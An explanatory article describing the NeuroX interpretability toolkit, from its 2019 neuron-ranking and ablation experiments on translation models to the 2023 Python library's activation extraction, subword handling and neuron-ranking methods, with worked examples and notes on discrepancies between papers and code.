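# NeuroX: a toolkit for analyzing individual neurons in language models

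## What NeuroX is, and what the 2019 program did

NeuroX is open-source software for analyzing the neurons of a trained language model, which are the individual numbers the model computes for each word of a text. It ranks the neurons by how much each one matters to a property of the text, such as past tense, or to the model's own task. A group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha built it with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

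NeuroX is the name of two programs. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) presented a graphical program at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) presented a redesigned version as a Python library. The project's web page, QCRI's *What is NeuroX?*, lists the two separately, as "Model Explorer" and "NeuroX Toolkit". The NeuroX code repository now holds the library, but its maintainers still ask users to cite the 2019 paper, so a reader often cannot tell from a citation which program a study used.

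The 2019 program's developers worked on recurrent translation models, which read a sentence word by word. Transformers have since displaced these models.

### Neurons, activations and concepts

A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a new vector for every word. If each layer of a translation model outputs 500 numbers per word, one layer turns the eight-word sentence *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities* into a grid of eight rows and 500 columns, or 4,000 numbers.

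In NeuroX, a neuron is one column of that grid: the 114th number, say, whatever the word. Its activation is the number in a single cell, for instance the value at "supported" in this sentence. The same neuron takes another value at "efforts", and it may take another value at "supported" in a different sentence, because the layers mix in context. (Many later papers use "neuron" for a unit inside a layer's feed-forward block, which is a different place in the model.)

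*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) loosely defines a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property. In its example, "committee", "efforts" and "authorities" belong to the concept "noun", and "supported" belongs to the concept "past-tense verb". The shared property can also be shallow, such as the ending "-ed".

To find out whether activations carry a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a word's label from its 500 activations while the translation model stays fixed. If the probe correctly labels words it has not seen, the activations contain information about tense. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish this from whether the translation model uses that information. To learn how a neuron affects the model's output, researchers have to change the neuron and observe what happens to the output.

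All the analyses in the 2019 program ended in a neuron ranking, a list of neurons in order of their estimated importance.

### The screen and its three analyses

Users uploaded a network they had already trained, along with new text, according to MIT News' *Putting neural networks under the microscope* (2019). The program displayed the source text and its translation, and highlighted where in the text a chosen neuron was active. The user picked an analysis to get a ranked list of neurons, each with an ID number, and could select a neuron to see the words on which it was most active. The screenshot in the demo paper shows two neurons, one for the end-of-sentence mark and one that tracks a word's position in the sentence. The user could also switch neurons off or change their values, then see the effect on the translation and its overall quality score.

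The program's individual model analysis needed only one model and sorted its neurons by a simple statistic of their activations, such as variance or distance from the mean. Dalvi and colleagues suggested using it to compare designs by training two similar models, one with layer normalization (which rescales a layer's outputs) and one without, and looking at how their neurons differ.

Linguistic Correlation Analysis required labeled text. It trained a linear probe to predict the labels and ranked neurons by their weights in the probe. The labels could be simple, such as a word's position in the sentence, or more complex, such as its semantic category.

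Cross-model analysis needed no labels, but it did need several models trained for the same task.

### Ranking neurons without labels

Cross-model analysis rests on a conjecture. If models that never shared any training nevertheless end up with similar neurons, those neurons probably matter to the task. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, took the idea from work on image recognition and applied it to translators. A translator of this kind has an encoder, which reads the source sentence and outputs a vector for each word, and a decoder, which writes the translation from those vectors. The ranking covers the top layer of the encoder and works like this:

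1. Train several models separately.
2. Run the same English text through every encoder and save the activations. Each neuron now has a record with one number per word of text. The example sentence adds eight entries to it.
3. Compare the neuron's record with that of every neuron in every other model, using the Pearson correlation coefficient ρ. This is 1 when two records rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls, and 0 when they have no linear relation.
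4. Score the neuron by its best matches, and sort the model's neurons by score.

The simplest score, maximum correlation, keeps the single best match anywhere:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m)=\max_{j,\;m'\neq m}\left|\rho\left(x_i^m,\,x_j^{m'}\right)\right|$$

Here $x_i^m$ is the record of neuron *i* in model *m*, and *j* runs over the neurons of each other model *m′*. The formula leaves out the sign of ρ because one model may mark the past tense with low values and another with high ones. For example, Bau and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between a neuron in an English–Arabic model and one in an English–French model, each of which was the best single predictor of tense in its own model.

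One good match is enough for a high MaxCorr. Minimum correlation is stricter. It finds the neuron's best partner in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of those matches:

$$\mathrm{MinCorr}(x_i^m)=\min_{m'\neq m}\;\max_{j}\left|\rho\left(x_i^m,\,x_j^{m'}\right)\right|$$

Suppose there are three models. Neuron A in the first model has a best match of 0.9 in the second and 0.3 in the third, and neuron B, also in the first, has a best match of 0.6 in both. MaxCorr ranks A higher, 0.9 to 0.6, while MinCorr ranks B higher, 0.6 to 0.3.

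Bau and colleagues also tried two scores that allow for information spread over many neurons. The first used linear regression to predict a neuron's activations from all the neurons of another model, then ranked neurons by the prediction error. The second used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to find weighted combinations of neurons that correlate across models. SVCCA therefore ranks directions in the 500-dimensional space rather than individual neurons.

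For the experiments, the researchers trained 18 models on United Nations documents, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and copying English. Each of the three models for a task trained on a separate set of 500,000 sentences. All 18 were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with two layers and vectors of 500 numbers.

The method may not require training 18 translation models to inspect one, which few users would want to do. Bau and colleagues also tried correlating a model's final state with earlier saved states from the same training run. Of the top 50 neurons, 34 in an English–Spanish model and 33 in an English–Arabic model matched those from the full comparison.

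A high rank doesn't show what a neuron responds to, so the researchers checked. In one English–Spanish model, position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in the activation of neuron 464, which ranked first by MaxCorr. Neuron 260, which ranked third, responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Eight of the top ten neurons by MinCorr tracked position. Neurons for adjectives, plural nouns and text inside parentheses were further down the MaxCorr list.

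They also found a neuron that responded strongly to numbers at the start of a sentence but not elsewhere, which fits the numbered paragraphs of UN resolutions. Hardly anyone would think of labeling a corpus for that, so it is probably the best example of why a method without labels is useful. In the copying models, no neuron's correlation with the English–Arabic tense neuron exceeded 0.33 in either direction. This suggests that a network is more likely to develop a clear tense neuron when it has to translate verbs than when it only repeats them.

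### Removing neurons from a running translator

Ablation tests whether a ranking reflects how much the neurons matter to translation. Bau and colleagues ran the encoder on the sentence as usual, then set the chosen neurons to zero for every word before running the decoder. With 50 neurons ablated, the decoder would receive eight vectors for the example sentence, all with zeros in the same 50 positions. They measured the damage in BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

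In an English–Spanish model, ablating the top 50 neurons, a tenth of the layer, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. MaxCorr, MinCorr and linear regression gave similar results, and the other language pairs showed the same trend. With SVCCA, removing five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, but one direction can draw on many neurons, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

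A companion paper, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), repeated the test on somewhat different translation models, in which 50 neurons made up only 2.5% of the total. Removing the top 50 again lowered scores by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered them by half a point.

They then ran the same test on the program's other analyses, and the individual model analysis did poorly. Its rankings by variance and by distance from the mean shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and ablating neurons in those orders harmed the translation less. Ablating neurons in the order given by Linguistic Correlation Analysis, for parts of speech and for semantic labels, also did less harm than using the cross-model ranking. This is expected, because a neuron can be very good at identifying nouns without the translator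 depending on it much.

The 2019 method of correlating neurons across separately trained models has since been used beyond translation models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied it to neurons in the feed-forward blocks of five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, a transformer language model. They added a control that the 2019 work lacked, subtracting from each neuron's best correlation the best it achieved against a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer. Between 4.7% and 5.7% of neurons, depending on the stage of training, exceeded their threshold of 0.5. Zeroing these "universal" neurons disrupted the model's predictions far more than zeroing the others. Nandan and colleagues report minimal change from removing all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. Such a large difference needs replication, but its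 direction agrees with the translation experiments.

### Changing neurons to change the translation

Manipulation goes a step further than ablation. The user sets a neuron to a chosen value, hoping to change the output in a particular way. To turn past into present, Bau and colleagues first looked for encoder neurons whose activation on an English word best predicted the tense of its translation. They then ran the encoder, overwrote the activation of the best neuron at each past-tense verb, and let the decoder continue. The new value was

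$$\alpha=\mu_1+\beta(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's mean activation for the property to change from (past), $\mu_2$ its mean for the property to change to (present), and β a setting the experimenter picks. With β = 0 the neuron sits at its past-tense mean, and with β = −1 at its present-tense mean. More negative values overshoot. If the means were −0.4 for past and 0.3 for present, β = −2 would give 1.0.

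In the example sentence, the English–Spanish model normally translated "supported" as *apoyó*, the simple past. With the tense neuron at −3 it wrote *apoyaba* ("was supporting"), and with the neuron at 0 it wrote *apoya* ("supports"). Chinese does not usually mark tense on the verb. There the researchers had to go to −50, and the model added an expression that means "is supporting". Bau and colleagues call these examples cherry-picked. The success rates for the English–Spanish model give a fairer picture:

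| Change attempted | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

An attempt counted as a success if the Spanish word matched to the altered English word had the desired property, even if the sentence was no longer a good translation. At the best tense setting, though, BLEU fell by only about 2 points. Many of the failures were verbs that lost their tense altogether, which happened in about a quarter of the attempts to change past to present and 42% of the attempts to change present to past.

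Moderate changes to a neuron associated with grammatical number turned *Las partes interesadas* ("the interested parties") into the correct singular, *La parte interesada*, with the article and adjective in agreement. Larger changes produced the nonsensical *Gran útil* (roughly "great useful").

Bau and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is, but changing more than five neurons did not help. The gender result matters most for judging the 2019 program because Dalvi and colleagues presented gender bias as the main use for manipulation. They wrote that a user could find the neurons responsible for gender and set them to get the desired one. Changing gender had worked only 21% of the time, so this use was not yet reliable. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the MIT researchers, told MIT News that it was "still a work in progress".

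### How general the 2019 program was

The 2019 version of NeuroX supported only one machine translation library and one neuron interpretation method, according to the 2023 library paper by Dalvi and two co-authors from the 2019 demo paper. The demo paper ends with a broader claim, that the toolkit "can be used to analyze any neural network model".

The discrepancy over methods is partly a matter of definition. In 2023 the program's authors used "neuron interpretation" for methods that rank neurons with respect to a concept, and of the three analyses in the 2019 program, only Linguistic Correlation Analysis does that. The discrepancy over models is harder to explain. The correlation formulas apply to any network whose activations can be saved, but the program also had to load the model, run it, and alter its neurons between encoder and decoder. Its authors later said it could do this only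 for models from a single translation library.

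## How the library collects and displays activations, and which models it supports

The 2023 library has three parts. The data processing code runs a model over a text and saves the activations. The interpretation code uses the saved activations, without running the model, to rank neurons by their importance to a concept. The analysis code tests the rankings and displays individual neurons. The user writes a short Python script that calls the three parts in turn, whereas the 2019 version had a graphical interface.

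### From a sentence to a table of numbers

The user supplies a model and a text file with one sentence per line and spaces between words. NeuroX's extractor loads the model and its tokenizer through Hugging Face's transformers, a Python library that can run most openly released language models. The extractor has the model return the output of every layer.

For BERT-base, a transformer that Google released in 2018, this gives 13 sets of vectors: one from the embedding layer, which turns each subword into its starting vector, and one from each of the 12 layers above it. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the model has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons, by the count that Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) use in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. The eight-word sentence about the committee becomes 8 × 9,984 = 79,872 numbers.

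When the library reads the saved file, it joins the 13 layers end to end, so each word has a single row of 9,984 numbers. Neuron 750 of layer 2, for example, is at position 2 × 768 + 750 = 2,286, counting from zero.

The extractor can also randomize the model's weights before running it, which provides a baseline. If a probe finds nouns just as well in the randomized model's activations, its success is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

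### Merging subwords back into words

Concept labels apply to words, but models process subwords, and each model's tokenizer splits words differently. Dalvi and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of "Mauritians", which BERT's tokenizer splits into *ma*, *uri*, *tian* and *s*, and GPT-2's into *M*, *aur*, *it* and *ians*. Both tokenizers split "good-looking" into three pieces at the hyphen. The tokenizer of FlauBERT, a French model, keeps *qu'* whole at the end of a text but splits it in two when *on* follows.

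The extractor therefore has to work out how many subwords belong to each word. For the phrase "A good-looking house", it does so as follows:

1. Place the letter "a" beside each word, on every side where the word has a neighbor. The middle word becomes "a good-looking a", the first becomes "A a" and the last becomes "a house".
2. Tokenize each of these strings, discard the added letters and any special markers, and count the remaining subwords. The counts are one, three and one.
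3. Run the whole phrase through the model and assign the subwords in order: one to "A", the next three to "good-looking" and the last to "house".

Some tokenizers split a word differently when it stands alone, so the added letter takes the place of the neighboring word. This should work for the FlauBERT example, where the split depends on whether anything follows *qu'*, but the count could still be wrong if the split depends on which word follows. The extractor stops with an error if the counts don't add up to the number of subwords in the sentence, although it would miss two opposite mistakes that cancel out.

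After matching subwords to words, the extractor reduces each word's subword activations to one number per neuron. It can take the first subword's value, the last one's (the default) or the average. If a neuron had the values 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.9 on the four pieces of "Mauritians", the word's activation would be 0.2, 0.9 or 0.35, respectively.

Researchers disagree about which is best. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of word forms in models from BERT to Llama 3.1, used the last subword because earlier work suggested that word-level meaning is found there. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used the first subword of each word in LLaMA-3-8B because averaging might dilute the signal with activations from later subwords. The last subword seems safer for models that process text from left to right, such as LLaMA and GPT-2. GPT-2's activations for the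 *M* of "Mauritians", for example, can't reflect the rest of the word because the model hasn't processed it yet.

If the tokenizer drops an unusual character, some words are left with no subwords. The extractor prints a warning and gives such a word a row of zeros, which a probe would then treat as real activations. If a sentence is too long for the model, the extractor cuts off the end. NeuroX's loading function later deletes sentences whose words, labels and activations don't match in number, and stops loading after 100 of them.

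### Storing the activations

Saving BERT-base activations for 100,000 words takes about 4 GB at 32 bits per number. Using 16 bits halves the file size but loses some precision. The documentation for this setting lists 16 bits as the default, but the code uses 32.

NeuroX can save activations as HDF5 or JSON. HDF5 is a binary format that is faster to read and write. JSON is plain text, which makes errors easier to find, but it stores every activation as a decimal number with up to eight places. In JSON, the same 100,000 words would take roughly 12 GB, and switching to 16 bits would hardly help because the numbers would still have about as many digits. Users can save only the layers they need or put each layer in its own file. A February 2022 request on NeuroX's *Issues* page to stop failed extractions from leaving partial files was still open in late 2023, so users may want to check that a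 file is complete before using it.

### Labeling words automatically

Many concepts have no labeled corpus. For these, the library can mark each word as a positive or negative example in three ways:

- **A word list.** With the list {*is*, *can*}, every occurrence of either word is a positive example.
- **A regular expression**, which is a pattern of characters. One such pattern matches words made up entirely of digits, and another could pick out years.
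- **A Python function** that takes a word and returns true or false, for instance according to whether the word ends in "-ing".

The labeling function then saves the words, their labels and their activations as a new dataset, ready for a probe.

All three methods label each word without using the sentence around it. The "-ing" rule labels "running" as positive, but also "king" and "morning", and it cannot distinguish the verb in "they are building a house" from the noun in "the building". A neuron that ranks highly on such labels may respond to spelling rather than grammar, so a corpus labeled by people is a better choice for a concept like "gerund".

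### Keeping one neuron from each correlated group

Many neurons in a model rise and fall together. An optional step groups such neurons and keeps one from each group, which leaves fewer for the ranking methods to search. It uses the Pearson correlation, as the 2019 cross-model analysis did, but between neurons of the same model. For neurons *x* and *y*, the distance is

$$d(x,y)=1-|\rho(x,y)|$$

so two neurons that always move in exact proportion, in the same or opposite directions, are at distance 0. NeuroX's clustering code starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, until the average distance between the members of any two groups exceeds 0.5. It then picks one neuron at random from each group.

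The step comes from the 2020 redundancy study, in which Dalvi and colleagues clustered the neurons of BERT and of XLNet, another transformer of similar size. They could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's, and new classifiers trained on the rest were as accurate, on average across a range of language tasks, as classifiers given every neuron. In a stricter clustering, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers.

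The 85% figure for BERT comes from using a distance threshold of 0.7, which lets groups of neurons merge when their members have an average absolute correlation of only 0.3. It therefore doesn't mean that 85% of BERT's neurons are copies of others. The neurons were also removed only from the classifiers' input, so BERT itself may still depend on them.

The random choice affects the interpretation of individual neurons, because a second run may keep different members of the same groups. The top-ranked neuron may also be closely correlated with neurons that the clustering step removed. Users can look these up because the function returns every neuron's group number. The documentation says that an alternative version of the function should give identical results, but that version keeps the sign of the correlation, so it places neurons that move in opposite directions far apart.

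### Looking at single neurons

The library can display a sentence with each word's background colored by one neuron's activation, red for negative values and blue for positive. The user gives NeuroX's visualizer a model name, a sentence, a layer and a neuron number. An optional filter limits the coloring to the words with the strongest activations in the sentence, positive or negative. The 2023 paper uses this display to show one neuron that responds to superlative adjectives and another that responds to gerunds.

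A second function searches a whole corpus for the words to which a neuron responds most. NeuroX computes a score for each distinct word *w*:

$$s(w)=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t\,:\,w_t=w}\left|\frac{a_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right|$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs, $a_t$ is the neuron's activation at position *t*, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations over the corpus. The score is the average distance between the neuron's activations on the word and its mean, in standard deviations. The function then divides all scores by the highest one.

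Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If "supported" occurs twice, with activations of 1.0 and 2.0, its distances are 2 and 4 and its score is 3. If "Kobe" occurs once, with an activation of −2.0, its score is 4 and it ranks first. The example shows two weaknesses of the function, which mixes words from both extremes of a neuron's range and can rank a word that occurs only once above a common one. Coloring some sentences that contain the top words is a quick way to check whether the list mixes extremes.

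Dalvi and colleagues list top words for 11 neurons in three models, including RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Four of them are:

| Model | Layer and neuron | Concept | Top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 9, 624 | Past-tense verb | supplied, deposited, supervised, paled, summoned |
| XLNet | 1, 585 | Verb in the third person singular | achieves, drops, installments, steps, lapses, refunds |
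| XLNet | 1, 557 | Place | Minneapolis, Polonnaruwa, Mwangura, Anuradhapura, Kobe |
| BERT | 2, 343 | Year | 1897, 1918, 1901, 1920, Alam |

The lists mostly fit the concepts, but "installments" is a plural noun. Several other words in that row can also be nouns, so the neuron may respond to a final "-s" rather than to verbs. The researchers label another neuron, in BERT's layer 0, as a gerund neuron. If that is the embedding layer, as in the library's usual numbering, the neuron cannot use the surrounding words to tell a verb from a noun.

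### Which models it works with

NeuroX's extractor needs a model that Hugging Face's library can load and that can run on a single sequence of subwords. This is a narrower range than in the 2023 paper, where Dalvi and colleagues write that NeuroX "supports all transformer-based models". T5, a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, also needs an input for its decoder, which the extractor doesn't provide, so the extractor should fail on T5 without changes to the code.

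The paper also describes a generic extractor for PyTorch models. It lists all the model's components in a file, then saves the activations of the ones the user chooses. However, NeuroX's documentation of the extraction package covers only the Hugging Face extractor, and the repository's README doesn't mention a generic one. Users who want components that the Hugging Face extractor doesn't cover will probably need to write their own extraction code.

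Support for OpenNMT-py, a machine translation library, was future work in the 2023 paper, and NeuroX's documentation still describes it as "planned in the near future".

Some evidence suggests that the extractor works on newer decoder-only models, the left-to-right type behind most chatbots. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) used NeuroX to extract activations in a study of four models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. They averaged activations over subwords instead of using the default.

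Size is a bigger obstacle with such models. Llama-2-7b produces 33 vectors per word, counting the embedding, and each has 4,096 numbers, which makes 135,168 neurons. Saving all their activations for 100,000 words would take about 54 GB at 32 bits, while a single layer would take 1.6 GB. Clustering all the neurons at once would require a correlation table with 18 billion entries, so users would have to work on a few layers at a time.

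The extractor can save activations in 16-bit precision, but it has no option to load the model at lower precision. Users who need that can load the model themselves and pass it to the function that processes one sentence at a time.

### What the saved activations leave out

A transformer layer has two main components. Its attention heads move information between words, and its feed-forward block then processes each word separately. In models such as Llama, each component adds its result to the vector that came from the layer below:

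$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+A_\ell+F_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $A_\ell$ is the combined output of the attention heads and $F_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block. BERT also rescales the vector after each addition.

The extractor saves only each layer's output, $h_\ell$. If a neuron's activation at the word "supported" rises from 0.2 in one layer to 0.9 in the next, the file doesn't show whether attention or the feed-forward block raised it, or which attention head was involved. The NeuroX repository lists "Attention and other module analysis" as a planned feature.

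For Llama and Qwen2 models, a recent version of Hugging Face's library normalizes the vectors of the last layer but returns those of earlier layers unchanged, according to a code check in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). An activation of 2.0 in the last layer is therefore not directly comparable with one of 2.0 in the layer before.

NeuroX files also leave out the units inside the feed-forward block, which many later papers call neurons. The block expands the vector, from 768 to 3,072 units in each layer of BERT-base, and then shrinks it back. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, describes one such neuron, number 9,333 in layer 27, that responds to words for groups or entities.

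## How the library ranks neurons and ablates them

Every ranking method in the library uses the saved activations and a label for each word. Before ranking, NeuroX can reduce the labels to two, such as "past-tense verb" and "other", and randomly discard examples from the larger group until the two groups are equal in size. Without this balancing, if one word in 20 is a past-tense verb, a probe could reach 95% accuracy by never predicting one.

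### The linear probe

Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which the library keeps from the 2019 program, trains a linear probe with one weight per neuron for each label. To score a label for a word, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. It then converts the scores of all the labels into probabilities. NeuroX's code trains the weights to minimize

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log P(c_t\mid a_t)+\lambda_1\sum|w|+\lambda_2\sqrt{\sum w^2}$$

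The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe assigns a high probability to each word's correct label $c_t$, given the word's activations $a_t$. The code averages it over each batch of *N* words (32 by default). The other two terms penalize large weights, and the user sets their strengths, λ₁ and λ₂.

Suppose two neurons have almost identical activations. The probe can give a weight of 1 to one of them or 0.5 to each, and its predictions will hardly change. The λ₁ sum is 1 either way, so this penalty doesn't favor splitting the weight. It also pushes weights toward zero when they contribute little, which favors a few specialized neurons. The λ₂ root falls from 1 to about 0.71 when the weight is split, so this penalty favors spreading weight across correlated neurons. Using both penalties is called elastic net regularization.

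The formula in Dalvi and colleagues' *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* has no square root in the last term. The same λ₂ therefore gives different penalties in the two versions, although according to NeuroX's documentation the square root makes no difference because λ₂ can be rescaled. If the squared weights add up to 100, the penalty is 100λ₂ in the paper and 10λ₂ in the code.

Both λ₁ and λ₂ are 0 by default, so a user who doesn't set them gets logistic regression without the elastic net. Setting them too high is also a problem because it makes the probe less accurate. In the 2018 paper's test on English parts of speech, accuracy was 94.0% without penalties, 93.4% with both at 0.00001 (the setting the researchers chose) and 46.1% with both at 0.01.

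### From weights to a ranking

To rank neurons for one label, the library sorts them by absolute weight. For several labels at once, it uses each label's weight mass, which is the sum of the absolute weights for that label. It raises a threshold from 0% to 100% of the weight mass, one percentage point at a time. At each step, it finds the smallest set of top neurons that reaches the threshold for each label and adds any new neurons to the ranking.

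Here is an example with four neurons and two labels, each with a weight mass of 1:

| Neuron | Absolute weight for label A | Absolute weight for label B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Neuron 1 is enough for label A until the threshold passes 50%, and neuron 3 is enough for label B until the threshold passes 60%, so the two tie at the start of the ranking. Neuron 2 enters at 51% and neuron 4 at 61%.

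The library lists tied neurons in arbitrary order. With 40 labels, up to 40 neurons can enter at the first step, so the top ten may be an arbitrary selection from them. The function also returns the positions where each step ends, so users can see which neurons are tied. They can choose smaller steps, but this won't separate the neurons that enter at the start.

The weights also depend on the scale of the activations, which the training code doesn't adjust. If one neuron's activations are ten times smaller than another's but otherwise identical, it needs ten times the weight to have the same effect on the probe. The penalties increase with the size of the weights, so the probe may rely more on neurons with large activations.

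### The 2018 experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on recurrent translation models and recurrent language models, which predict the next word. They trained most probes on 20,000 sentences that standard tagging programs had labeled, and tested them on 4,000 more. The labels covered parts of speech, word forms (morphology) and meaning.

They first compared the probes with a simple baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. For the English–French translation model, the probe reached 93.5% on English parts of speech, against 91.6% for the baseline, and 90.1% on semantic tags, against 84.2%. In two of the 12 comparisons, both on French, the probe did worse than the baseline, though the paper's text mentions only one of them.

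The researchers then tested the rankings in two ways. They kept the top or bottom neurons, set the rest to zero in the test data and ran the same probe again. They also trained a new probe on only the neurons they had kept. The results for English parts of speech were:

| Neurons kept | Translation model, same probe | Translation model, new probe | Language model, same probe | Language model, new probe |
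|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 62.4% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 72.4% | 89.4% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% | 24.7% | 79.2% |

The large gaps with the same probe are weak evidence for the ranking. The ranking comes from that probe's weights, so the bottom neurons are the ones it hardly uses, and large gaps are almost guaranteed. The top neurons still did better with new probes, which are a fairer test. However, a new probe reached 80.6% accuracy with the bottom 10% of the translation model's neurons, so information about parts of speech is spread widely. Even with the top 20%, a new probe was slightly less accurate than the baseline.

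New probes trained on the top 10% of neurons beat those trained on the bottom 10% by 12.8 points for the translation models and 25.5 points for the language models, averaged over parts of speech and semantic tags. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information over more neurons. They add that the difference could come from the models' design, because the translation encoder read text in both directions and the language model in only one.

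The researchers measured how widely the translation models spread each concept by counting the neurons that made up the top 25% of its weight mass. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons, the end-of-sentence mark took fewer than ten, and months took a couple. These counts depend partly on the penalties, since a higher λ₁ concentrates the weight in fewer neurons.

Related concepts shared some neurons. All forms of adjectives had some neurons in common, while comparatives and superlatives also had their own. Even the month neuron, number 1,925, was not perfectly specific, since its top ten words were nine months and "presidential".

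### Probeless

Probeless ranks neurons without training a probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced it as a fast alternative that avoids the limitations of probes. For each neuron, NeuroX computes the mean activation $\mu_c$ on the words with each label *c*, then adds up the absolute differences between one label's mean and all the others:

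$$R(n,c)=\sum_{k\neq c}|\mu_c-\mu_k|$$

For example, take two neurons and three labels:

| Neuron | Mean on nouns | Mean on verbs | Mean on adjectives | Noun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |

Neuron 1 ranks first for nouns. Neuron 2 barely separates nouns from verbs, but its mean on adjectives is so different from its mean on nouns that it still gets over half of neuron 1's score. To rank neurons over all labels, the library sums the differences between every pair of labels, which gives 1.6 for neuron 1 and 1.4 for neuron 2.

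Probeless ignores how much activations vary within a label. If neuron 1's activations on nouns ranged from −5 to 7, its noun score would still be 1.5, even though you often couldn't tell a noun from a verb by its activation. Neurons with large activations also tend to have large differences between means. Every label counts equally, so a label with only a few examples can affect the ranking as much as a common one.

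*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives a different formula for Probeless. It subtracts the neuron's mean activation on all other words from its mean activation on the concept's words, and keeps the sign. A neuron that marks nouns with strongly negative values would therefore rank near the bottom under this formula but near the top in the library.

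### IoU

IoU stands for "intersection over union". As Fan and colleagues define it, a neuron is active on a word if its activation exceeds a threshold δ, which is a percentile of the activations. The score measures the overlap between the words on which the neuron is active and the words that belong to the concept *C*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n,C)=\frac{\text{number of words that are active and in }C}{\text{number of words that are active or in }C}$$

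The library's IoU function scores a neuron by average precision rather than intersection over union. It first sets every activation between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero, then sorts the words by activation, from highest to lowest. At each word that belongs to the concept, it calculates the share of words so far that belong to the concept. The score is the average of these shares.

Suppose the concept is "noun" and a neuron has activations of 0.9 on "committee", 0.7 on "supported", 0.5 on "efforts", 0.2 on "authorities" and 0 on the other four words of the example sentence.

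- **IoU:** With δ = 0.4, the neuron is active on "committee", "supported" and "efforts". Two of these are nouns, and four words are active or nouns, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. With δ = 0.6 it would be 1/4.
- **Average precision:** The nouns are first, third and fourth in the sorted list. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the score is 0.81.

Average precision uses the whole order, so it depends less on the choice of threshold. Both scores use signed activations, so a neuron that marks nouns with negative values gets a low score. Both scores handle only one concept at a time.

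Fan and colleagues describe their methods as available in NeuroX, so it is unclear whether the IoU results in their paper come from their formula or from average precision. The library's function also overwrites the table it receives when it sets small activations to zero, so users who plan to run other methods on the same data need to give it a copy.

### The Gaussian probe

The methods above either score each neuron separately or read all the weights from one trained probe. The Gaussian probe builds its list one neuron at a time, choosing the neuron that adds the most to those already on the list.

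NeuroX first fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations for each label. Each distribution has a mean $\mu_c$ for every neuron and a covariance table $\Sigma_c$, which records how the neurons vary together. To see what a set *S* of neurons can predict, the code takes only their means and covariances and computes

$$P(c\mid a_S)=\frac{\pi_c\,\mathcal N(a_S;\mu_{c,S},\Sigma_{c,S})}{\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(a_S;\mu_{k,S},\Sigma_{k,S})}$$

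where $\pi_c$ is the share of words with label *c*, and $\mathcal N$ is the height of the bell curve at the word's activations $a_S$. It then tries adding each remaining neuron and keeps the one with the highest estimated mutual information, which is the amount that the activations reveal about the label:

$$I(S)=H(C)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\log_2 P(c_t\mid a_{t,S})$$

$H(C)$ measures how uncertain the labels are when no activations are known. It is the same for every set of neurons, so the code in effect chooses the neuron that makes the correct labels most probable. Fan and colleagues describe the method in these terms.

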